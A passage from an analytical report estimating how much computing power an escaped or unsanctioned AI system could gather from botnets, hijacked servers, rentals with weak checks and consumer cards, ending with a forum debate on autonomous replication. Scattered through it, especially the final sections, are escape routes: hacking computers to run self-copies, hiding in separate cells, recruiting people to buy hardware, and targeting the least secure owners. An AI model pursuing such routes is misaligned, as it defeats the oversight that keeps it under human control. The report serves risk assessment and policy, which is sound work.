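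Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, but did somewhat worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

### Training on gaming cards

Volunteers with consumer hardware have trained models too. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a 2021 project that took 22 days to finish a training job that would have taken a server with eight NVIDIA V100 chips more than three months. Pluralis, a company that develops software for this kind of training, later trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer cards.

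Its latest run, Pluralis-8B, is the best evidence on what a pool of gaming computers could do. Avraham and colleagues report that it processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The software divided the model into seven groups of layers, with several machines holding copies of each, and sent each text along the fastest route. Machines with the same layers averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued. The pool trained at 63% of the efficiency of a group of H100s in a data centre.

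But the pool was small. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could have done. That implies a peak of 40 quadrillion operations per second, about as much as 41 H100s at 16-bit precision. The pool also included some of the company's own machines.

The company's machines, which had fast, reliable connections, also did all the averaging, because a contributor who dropped out partway through would have spoiled the result. Contributors needed 200 megabits per second in both directions and round trips of no more than 80 milliseconds. In simulated tests at 50 and 100 megabits per second, more of the exchanges failed. A typical home upload speed is 60 megabits per second, well below the requirement. A machine that sent data at 200 megabits per second all day would upload about 2 terabytes, which its owner or internet provider might well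 notice.

Machines that joined the run only briefly were of little use. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and a newcomer's copy of its layers was usually out of date. It had to follow the run for 400 steps and then train for another 100 before its work counted. Each step took about 50 seconds, so the wait was nearly seven hours. If each home computer were on for six or seven hours a day, in line with the share of Torpig's machines that were online at once, most would be switched off before they contributed anything. A designer could shorten the wait, but this would somewhat reduce the quality of the averaging.

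Orion-100B shows that splitting by layers also works for larger models, but the run was a test of the system and stopped after two days. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that single A100s in five American data centres trained at 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Training paused for 22 minutes after every 100 minutes, so overall efficiency was probably nearer 53%. The run processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, plans to move to mixed hardware, then to machines that can disappear at short notice, and finally to consumer computers.

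Three of the four runs in the table ran on data-centre chips with fast connections. In all four, the owners had agreed to take part. They installed the software, opened the necessary network ports and left their machines running, sometimes for payment. An unsanctioned system using hijacked home computers would have none of that cooperation. Unlike the public projects, it would not have to check for cheating contributors, but it would still need to catch errors from faulty hardware. Splitting a model by layers across machines would also keep any single victim from finding a complete copy.

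### How far it could scale

Epoch AI concludes that training a frontier model over the internet is probably technically possible. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, and that sending data during computing would double that again. Because larger models need proportionally more text, a model 16 times larger takes about 256 times as much compute. That would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.5% of the 6 × 10²⁶ used in the table. Epoch AI cautions that not all of these methods will work at scale or in combination.

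Finding enough chips is the harder problem. The largest active decentralised training network that Epoch AI found in late 2025 was about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. Such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier training about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will this decade.

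It bases its upper limits on two earlier networks, including Folding@home, whose announced peak of 2.4 exaFLOP/s would give 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. But that peak was x86-equivalent, and the more careful count of 0.53 native exaFLOP/s would give only about 5 × 10²⁴. Newer cards would make up the difference. If 280,000 people each lent an RTX 4060 running at 10% efficiency, the cards would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations in 100 days.

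The other network is Bitcoin's, with an estimated $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin miners bought their machines because mining paid, so this limit applies only to a project that could offer similar income.

The same methods also help large owners. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. With its own high-speed links, the company would lose much less efficiency than a pool of home computers.

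### Efficiency factors for three jobs

The table turns this evidence into values of the efficiency factor for single cards in separate homes.

| Job | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model that fits on one card | 35% | 60% | 100% |
| Running a model split across many cards | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Training | 3% | 10% | 60% |

For small models, the low value comes from an RTX 4060 running a 12-billion-parameter model with its memory full, and the high value comes from the same card running a 4-billion-parameter model.

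For large models, the gaming cards in the trillion-parameter example reached between 0.5 and 3% of their peak. If data-centre chips reach about 20% on the same job, the gaming cards are 2.5 to 15% as efficient. The middle value is nearer the bottom of this range because the attention cache fills up first. The high value comes from the 14 Petals machines, which ran a smaller model over better connections than most homes have. Each text would also be generated too slowly for many tasks, which these values don't reflect.

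The training estimate starts from the 63% that Pluralis-8B achieved and divides it by six, the factor Epoch AI gives for 10,000 copies of a model. The low value also allows for homes with less than a third of the upload speed that Pluralis required. A few dozen machines with good connections might reach the high value.

Hijacked or rented servers with eight linked chips need different factors from home computers. One such server can hold a model of nearly a trillion parameters, so it loses almost nothing when running it. In the INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B training runs, the servers kept 83 to 95% of their computing time. For home computers, the 20% assumed for the invented country was too low for small models and too high for the other two jobs.

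## How falling compute requirements change the gap

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls sixfold per year, according to the central estimate. At that rate, a training run that would take 10,000 H100e about 290 days today would take eight days two years from now, so a pool of captured or rented chips can reach a fixed level of ability without adding machines. The largest owners of chips benefit from the same improvements, so the pool doesn't necessarily catch up with them. Its operators may not need to train anything, though, because open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by about three to six months.

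### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers call the fall in compute requirements algorithmic progress. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured it by counting the operations needed to match a past result in later years. Matching AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimated gain of threefold a year.

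Language models are harder to compare over long periods because they soon get nearly everything right on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. They then related ability to training compute:

**ability = k × ln(training operations) + b**

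*k* is how much ability rises with training compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only needs to match last year's ability can therefore cut training compute until the loss of ability cancels that gain. The natural logarithm of the cut is 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, so the cut is about 5.9-fold.

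The estimate depends heavily on *k*. The three Llama generations imply yearly gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, with intervals that run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure, from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it. They got ninefold when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

Progress may have sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models, before reinforcement learning, predicted unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The error (log-perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But errors also fall when a developer uses more chips, so this is not a rate of algorithmic progress.

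A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), attributes the jump to a backlog, saying that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If that is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Anthropic's error curve also fell sharply with an unreleased model from November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A backlog at OpenAI can't explain that, although a larger training run could. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the Anthropic curve, warns that the measure leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning.

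### Training with 10²⁶ operations

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. 机器之心 reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) adds in a discussion thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That limit is a sixth of the 6 × 10²⁶ operations this report used earlier as a round figure for the largest models of 2025.

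An H100 peaks at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and delivers about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, in a large training run. Ten thousand of them do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days and cost about $235 million at the median rental price. If the operations needed to reach a given ability fell sixfold each year, a model of the same ability would take one thirty-sixth as many after two years, and the same chips would finish in eight days for about $6.5 million.

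| Pool | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e in linked servers | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days | 1.3 days |
| 1,000 H100e in linked servers | 7.9 years | 480 days | 80 days | 13 days |
| 100 H100e in linked servers | 79 years | 13 years | 2.2 years | 130 days |

The second row also applies to 10,000 H100e of gaming cards in separate homes, if slow connections cut their training efficiency to 10%. Falling compute requirements would also help volunteers who train models over the internet. Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet so far, used 5 × 10²³ operations, 200 times less than 10²⁶. If requirements fall sixfold a year, a run of that size three years from now would match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations.

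These figures probably make training look easier than it is. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models allows for Anthropic's largest ones to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods need about a third as many, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶.

Some models also learn partly from the output of a larger model, a method called distillation. A count of the operations in the smaller model's training run leaves out the computing used for the larger one, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation. An unsanctioned system without access to the larger model would need another model to learn from.

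Even so, backslashN considers the Anthropic figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make all algorithmic advances public, assuming inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If those advances let much smaller clusters train dangerous models, that assumption fails sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that monitoring must cover more compute over time, or start out broad, to keep detecting training runs that reach a given level of ability.

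A fixed legal threshold has the same weakness. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a developer could match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using 2.8 × 10²³, about half of what Covenant-72B used.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including those who spend the most, gets a better model for the same money.

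Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a particular dangerous ability. The large investor is the first to train one, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual can do so, the investor's models are far better.

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long the wait would be. If two developers use the same methods, the smaller one matches the larger one's current ability after:

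**years of delay = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain)**

If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a pool with a hundredth of a large developer's compute would take ln 100 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years to match what the developer can do today, whatever the developer does in the meantime. But if the developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the pool stays the same size, the developer will have 250 times as much compute as the pool a year from now. Matching the developer's ability at that point would take the pool another 3.1 years, or 4.1 years from today. The pool therefore still reaches each fixed level of ability, but it falls further behind the frontier.

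The larger developer's lead may protect people from some dangers but not others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large owners could use their better models to find security flaws before weaker models exploit them. But they warn that a better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. The lead also matters less where extra ability stops being useful, as in reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

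The formula also assumes that everyone has the same methods, but leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's design and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Outsiders have to wait for leaks, rediscover the methods or hire people who know them, which lengthens the delay. However, a system that escaped from a leading developer might take some of the developer's methods with it.

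### Whether small pools gain as much

The sixfold estimate assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, together with other studies' estimates for those they didn't, account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

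Most of the missing gain appears to come from improvements that help more as training runs grow. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to Transformers, the type in use today. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the typical training run of 2023, about 10²² operations, gives Transformers a 352-fold advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain at that scale across all the improvements they considered, or 2.1-fold a year. They conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones.

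The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But Patel and Han (2026) also found modest gains at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain, for a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. They think data quality matters more for small models, because large ones can learn from a lot of poor text without harm. Small users may therefore benefit more than large ones from better public datasets.

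The table applies the different rates to 10,000 H100e, which today need 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and to a pool with one-hundredth of a large developer's compute.

| Yearly gain | What the estimate covers | Days needed after two years | Years for the smaller pool to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | very small runs, 2012–2023 | 129 | 11.4 |
| 1.9× | runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 80 | 7.2 |
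| 2.1× | extrapolation to about 10²² operations, 2012–2023 | 66 | 6.2 |
| 3× | earlier estimate for language models | 32 | 4.2 |
| 6× | most capable models, central estimate | 8 | 2.6 |
| 9× | models with the best algorithms | 4 | 2.1 |

The slowest rates understate how quickly compute requirements fall for the pools that matter here. In a month, a pool of 1,000 H100e can do about 10²⁴ operations, 100,000 times as many as Patel and Han's largest runs used and about 80 times as many as the typical 2023 run. Improvements that help only at larger scales would already help such a pool.

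Compute requirements may fall more slowly for a pool that doesn't grow than for frontier developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why with invented numbers. Suppose a company's new model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about threefold. If the company instead tries the new methods at last year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain is only 2.5-fold. A captured pool gets the smaller gain because it can't add compute to make the most of a new method. Davidson guesses that the difference is small when companies measure progress every few months.

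For a pool of about 1,000 H100e, a reasonable estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls two- to sixfold a year. At that rate, a pool with 100 times less compute than a large developer would take about three to seven years to match that developer's current ability.

### Downloading instead of training

An unsanctioned system that only needs to run a capable model can download one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models lag behind commercial ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available commercial model had reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. Amazon's Ergo, the best American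 open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give similar lags but different trends. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been about four months behind since January, slightly more than in October 2025, according to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is doubtful because the gap in Epoch AI's index has widened.

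All of these figures compare publicly available models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last was considerably more capable than anything the company had released. The lag behind the developers' own best models is therefore longer than three to six months.

The best open-weight models also need more than a gaming computer. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. One server with eight H100s can barely hold them, and it rents for about $20,000 a month. A system with that much income could run a model about six months behind the public frontier. A system that had only captured gaming cards would have to split the model across dozens of homes or use a smaller one.

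In an August 2025 text preserved by the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found that models small enough to fit on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, lagged the best models by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers of small models often tune them to particular tests.

Only about 1% of the computers in Valve's September 2026 survey had an RTX 5090 or RTX 4090. A typical gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters, whereas Epoch AI's comparison allowed up to 40 billion. Puri found that the model size needed to reach a particular test score fell about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a model could shrink from 40 billion to 12 billion parameters in about six months. Adding those six months to the lag for top consumer cards, a typical gaming card might be 12 to 18 months behind the frontier. This assumes that the trend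 also holds for more demanding abilities, which is uncertain.

Running a model of a given ability is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, so a pool with fixed hardware would gain less. Some progress also comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth ten times as much training compute, though each answer takes much more computing. A pool that downloads such a model avoids the training but must do the extra computing for every answer.

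### Harm that needs very little compute

Some kinds of harm may already need so little computing that the size of the pool hardly matters. Puri averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions, then tracked the size of the smaller models that exceeded each score level. The tenfold fall was for an average score of 35%, when the best model on the list scored 52%. Each test gave similar results on its own.

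Puri then estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based each campaign on a real case, such as the automated accounts that spread disinformation around the Brexit referendum. Puri then divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing each piece required on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. Because many details were uncertain, Puri repeated the calculation with different values.

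Ten V100s, which a buyer could get second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. The V100's fastest format is 16-bit, so by the H100e rule ten of them equal about 0.6 H100e, the same as ten RTX 4060s. A hijacked server with eight H100s would have more than enough compute for any of these campaigns.

Puri assumes the campaigns use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry them out. High test scores are weak evidence, because developers may have tuned the models to the tests. Experiments with people are more convincing. In one that Puri cites, open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. Extra compute may therefore add little to political persuasion, but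 finding new software flaws and running a long operation without help are probably harder for small models.

Stricter limits on compute would do little against these campaigns. Puri measured ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and detecting spam, and found that each needed more compute than any of the campaigns. Tightening a limit would therefore stop those uses before it stopped the campaigns.

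## Adding up the pools: how high the ceiling is

An unsanctioned AI system that matched the largest known botnet and the largest known server hijacking, and rented another 1,000 H100e, would have about 62,000 H100e on paper. That is 0.12% of the 50 million H100e of AI chips sold by late 2026. Because home machines are often offline and poorly connected, the system could do only as much work as about 14,000 data-centre H100s on small models and 2,400 on large ones. A system far better at breaking into computers than any past criminal might hold 276,000 H100e, under 0.6% of the chips sold.

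### A botnet, step by step

A botnet of 10 million PCs would be slightly larger than the highest estimates for Conficker and ZeroAccess. If 12% of the PCs have a separate graphics card, the operator has 1.2 million cards. At 0.05 H100e per card, their nominal total is 60,000 H100e. If a third are online at any moment, 20,000 H100e remain. At 20% efficiency, these do the work of about 4,000 H100s in a data centre.

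Each step probably overestimates the botnet's computing power. Torpig had 27% of its machines online at once and ZeroAccess about 11%, so a third is a high estimate. If infected PCs were also half as likely as others to have a graphics card, and their cards were half as fast, the answer would fall to 1,000.

The 20% is a placeholder, because efficiency depends on the job. The middle estimates for gaming cards in separate homes were 60% for small models, 5% for models split across many cards and 10% for training. At those efficiencies, the botnet does the work of 12,000, 1,000 or 2,000 data-centre H100s respectively. These figures can't be added together, because a card can do only one job at a time.

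### Every pool in one table

The third column gives the largest capture on record and how its size is known. The fourth converts that capture to today's hardware, with its share of the 50 million H100e in brackets. The last three columns give the work it could do, measured in data-centre H100s.

| Pool | Stock, million H100e | Largest capture on record | Nominal H100e today | Small models | Large models | Training |
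|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' graphics cards | 14 | 280,000 cards (measured) | 17,000 (0.03%) | 6,100 | 510 | 1,000 |
| Paid owners' graphics cards | 14, the same cards | about 24 million cards (inferred from hash rate) | 1.4 million (2.8%) | 840,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Infected PCs with graphics cards | 14, the same cards | 7–9 million PCs (reported) | 60,000 (0.12%) | 12,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
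| AI laptops, phones and similar devices | 25 | over 10 million TV boxes and similar (reported) | 500 (0.001%) | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Hijacked servers | 0.07 exposed (assumed) | about 3,000 servers (assumed from "thousands") | 1,000 (0.002%) | 600 | 420 | 320 |
| Rented with weak checks | 0.2–0.7 (assumed) | $3.5 million of cloud services (court case) | 55 (0.0001%) | 55 | 55 | 50 |

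Each H100e figure is a count multiplied by the assumed performance of an average chip. The last three columns also depend on assumptions about time. They assume that volunteers' cards are online 60% of the time, which is Anderson's figure for desktops. Miners' cards need no such adjustment because their hash rate already counts only working cards. Hijackers are assumed to get 60% of a server, the share that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers typically took to avoid notice.

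The hijacked servers lose some speed when they split a job. The table counts them at 70% of full speed for running large models, based on Petals' test with A100s in separate servers, and at 53% for training, based on Orion-100B. Both experiments used only willing participants.

Paid owners account for about 18 times the nominal compute of all the other captures in the table combined, but no single person ever controlled Ethereum's miners. The other captures add up to less than 80,000 H100e.

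### What cannot be added

The first three rows draw on the same graphics cards, so the total counts those cards only once. Adding the laptops and phones gives 39 million H100e (range 16 to 81 million), equivalent to 78% of the AI chips sold. Reaching this physical ceiling for consumer hardware would require control of every gaming computer and AI-capable phone in the world.

The 50 million already includes the hijacked and rented chips, but at this scale subtracting them from the legitimate side hardly changes the comparison. Gaming cards that owners list on rental marketplaces are counted twice, as consumer cards and as rentals, but they amount to at most 30,000 H100e.

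The captures themselves overlap little. If 24 million of the 190 million desktop cards were doing paid work, a botnet of 1.2 million cards chosen at random from the 190 million would include about 150,000 of those 24 million.

Combining some of these pools is a harder problem, because recruiting volunteers or paid owners requires a public appeal, while a botnet needs secrecy. If an operator infected 30 million PCs, software companies would look for the malware, which would make it harder to keep control of a few thousand quietly hijacked servers. Paying enough owners to match the Ethereum miners would cost billions of dollars a year, and anyone with that much money could rent data-centre chips instead.

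The pools also can't all work on one large job, because machines on home connections are too slow to share a training run with hijacked servers. The total in the training column is therefore the combined computing power of several separate runs.

### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below cover the computing power one intruder might control at once. They leave out volunteers and paid owners for the reasons above. Every input is an assumption, though most are based on documented evidence.

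| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs under one controller | 1 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Share with a graphics card | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| H100e per card | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Share online at once | 11% | 33% | 60% |
| Hijacked data-centre chips, H100e | 200 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Rented chips, H100e | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Nominal total, H100e** | **1,750** | **62,000** | **276,000** |
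| Share of AI chips sold | 0.004% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Usable for small models | 230 | 14,000 | 170,000 |
| Usable for large models | 140 | 2,400 | 46,000 |
| Usable for training | 110 | 3,200 | 49,000 |

In the low case, the intruder controls a fifth as many servers as the first ShadowRay campaign did, rents about as much computing power as Parks obtained by fraud, and infects fewer and weaker PCs. The middle case matches the record for botnets and hijacked servers and adds 1,000 rented H100e, which cost $2.5 million a month. The high case goes well beyond the record, with a worm as large as the biggest of the early 2000s, 0.1% of the world's AI chips hijacked, and $25 million a month for renting.

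The low case uses the low efficiencies for home computers. The high case uses 100% efficiency for small models but keeps the middle values for the other two jobs, because the best results came from a few dozen machines with good connections. It also assumes each hijacked or rented server has eight linked chips, so these servers lose almost nothing on large models.

The total depends most on how much the intruder captures, though the kind of machine that matters most varies with the job. For small models, the number of infected PCs matters most. Moving it from its low to its high value, with the other inputs at their middle values, raises the total from 2,800 to 38,000. Doing the same with time online, the next most important input for home PCs, raises the total only from 5,600 to 23,000.

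For large models, the total depends most on the number of hijacked data-centre chips, which moves it from 2,100 to 32,000. Tripling the number of infected PCs would add only 2,000.

New data-centre chips arrive faster than an intruder could plausibly collect machines. At the latest quarterly rate, Broadcom ships enough of Google's TPUs in less than two weeks to equal the combined computing power of all the pools in the high case.

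The percentages also overstate how much the scattered pool matters for running AI agents, because H100e doesn't measure memory or fast links, where data centres have a growing advantage.

### A small share can run many copies

The middle case amounts to about an eighth of one percent of the world's AI chips, but it includes some 400,000 graphics cards online at any moment. A card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters, so the system could run up to 400,000 copies of a small model. Even the low case has several thousand cards online.

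Whether the share or the absolute amount matters depends on the question. Share matters in a contest, such as training better models than the leading companies, or finding and fixing software flaws faster than an attacker can use them. Share also affects detection, because a pool that is small relative to the total could fall within inspectors' margin of error, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes.

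Many harms depend on the absolute amount of computing power. The ten V100s that exceeded Puri's upper estimates for disinformation, phishing and fraud campaigns equal about 0.6 H100e, and the low case has nearly 400 times that. Puri's estimates are uncertain, but one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover a large part of the range for every campaign. Most of the campaigns are also easy to spread over several machines.

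### The 2024 debate on autonomous replication

A 2024 forum debate covers much of this ground without the numbers. It began with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post *Here is a little Q&A* (2024), about AI systems that can copy themselves to new computers and adapt to attempts to stop them. He argued that if a rented chip costs $1 an hour and the system can earn more than that with it, the system can pay for more copies and keep growing. He expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought nobody could get rid of a fully adaptive system, because it would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

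The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that such a system would have to evade shutdown while keeping pace with leading companies that have far more computing power. He also doubted that it could grow unnoticed: "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are". He thought it would be hard to stop its crimes but relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute. A system spending millions of dollars on chips would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and the police have many ways to find such organisations.

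Hjalmar Wijk replied that shutting down every such system might be quite hard. He pointed to the many untracked gaming cards and H100s that he could buy or rent from a wide range of places with minimal identity checks. A system could recruit people to buy cards in shops, set up fake start-ups, and place its machines in ordinary offices or with data-centre operators who ask few questions. It might organise itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so finding one wouldn't expose the rest.

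Wijk thought the world could shut these systems out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen as governments and companies handled new chips more carefully. He did not claim that the systems could get 5% or more of the world's chips.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Ngo's point about payment. He thought cutting off legitimate compute could be quite difficult, because it would mean stopping people from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight H100s. Another participant had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

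Much of the disagreement over these claims disappears when they include amounts. Those three servers would cost about $60,000 a month at the 2026 median price, an order no provider would find unusual. A hundred cells with one server each would have 800 H100e in total and cost about $2 million a month. No single rental would draw attention, though the income needed to pay for them all might.

Ngo's argument is much stronger for amounts of computing power that could challenge a leading company. Five percent of the chips sold is 2.5 million H100e, nine times the high case, and renting that many would cost about $6 billion a month. The evidence therefore supports Ngo on whether the copies could compete, but Wijk on whether anyone could remove them all.

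One commenter suggested that a system good at hacking might take over more than 90% of the internet and have more compute than the AI companies. That is possible in nominal terms, since 90% of consumer graphics cards would amount to 12.6 million H100e, seven times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if a third of the cards were online and ran large models at 5% efficiency, they would do the work of only about 210,000 H100s, an eighth of OpenAI's total. On small models they would do the work of 2.5 million, more than OpenAI had.

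The participants also discussed a world that tries to slow AI development. In that world, the size of the leading companies' lead matters less because they would not be using all their chips to extend it. Ngo argued that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle escaped systems. Greenblatt put the chance that Ngo was right at perhaps 60%, and thought that powerful escaped AI systems might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

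Épiphanie Gedeon thought that requiring identity checks at all providers was feasible and would slow an escaped system's first steps a lot. In 2026 prices, the checks would have to cover orders as small as $20,000 a month, the cost of one server with eight H100s. Gedeon was unsure whether an escaped system would stop growing or keep gaining in ability.

### Thousands of copies on a small data centre

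The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt worked out how much hardware an escaped system would need in a scenario set around 2030. In it, an AI with a strong drive to acquire information hacks into computers to run more copies of itself. It avoids the largest data centres because they are well guarded, and takes over smaller ones or a botnet instead.

He assumed that the model needs at most 10¹⁴ operations per token and that a human thinks at about four tokens per second. One copy running at human speed then needs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10¹⁸ operations per second are enough for 2,500 copies. In a week, they do about 50 years of thinking.

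At 16-bit precision, 10¹⁸ operations per second is the peak speed of about 1,000 H100s. Steinhardt's example of a smaller data centre was CoreWeave, which then had at least 3,500 H100s, so an intruder would have needed about 30% of them to reach that speed. CoreWeave's stock of chips has since grown more than 200-fold, so the same intruder would now need less than 0.2% of it. The first ShadowRay attackers probably held about 1,000 H100e too, although their chips were spread across many organisations.

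Steinhardt's botnet falls short of the computing power it would need. Systems engineers he consulted expected a large model spread over consumer machines to run about 1,000 times less efficiently than on specialised hardware, so the botnet would need 10²¹ operations per second, or about a million H100e. His largest estimate was 10 million infected machines, 30% of them with chips doing 30 trillion operations per second. That comes to 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 90,000 H100e, compared with 60,000 in the middle case above.

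The 5% efficiency in the middle case, which would make the botnet look adequate, comes from a model with a trillion parameters. But at two operations per parameter, Steinhardt's upper limit of 10¹⁴ operations per token implies a model of about 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fill 25,000 gigabytes, so the model would need a chain of more than 4,000 gaming cards with 6 gigabytes free on each. With 40 milliseconds per hop, every token would take nearly three minutes, so the engineers' pessimism seems right for a model of that size.

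Steinhardt also considered the botnet less likely than the data centre. He thought a capable system might close the gap by infecting more machines or by training smaller copies of itself to run on them. Better algorithms that shrink the model would also help, much more than infecting another million PCs.

### The least secure 0.1%

In an online discussion of the AI 2027 scenario, one commenter argued that an escaped AI wouldn't need to beat good security. The scenario's fictional company can run about a million copies of its AI with 15% of the world's AI compute, so one copy needs about 0.000015% of the total. The commenter reasoned that many small owners must have that much. The AI could try to hack all of them and accept getting caught some of the time, or hack only the least secure 0.1% and hope never to get caught.

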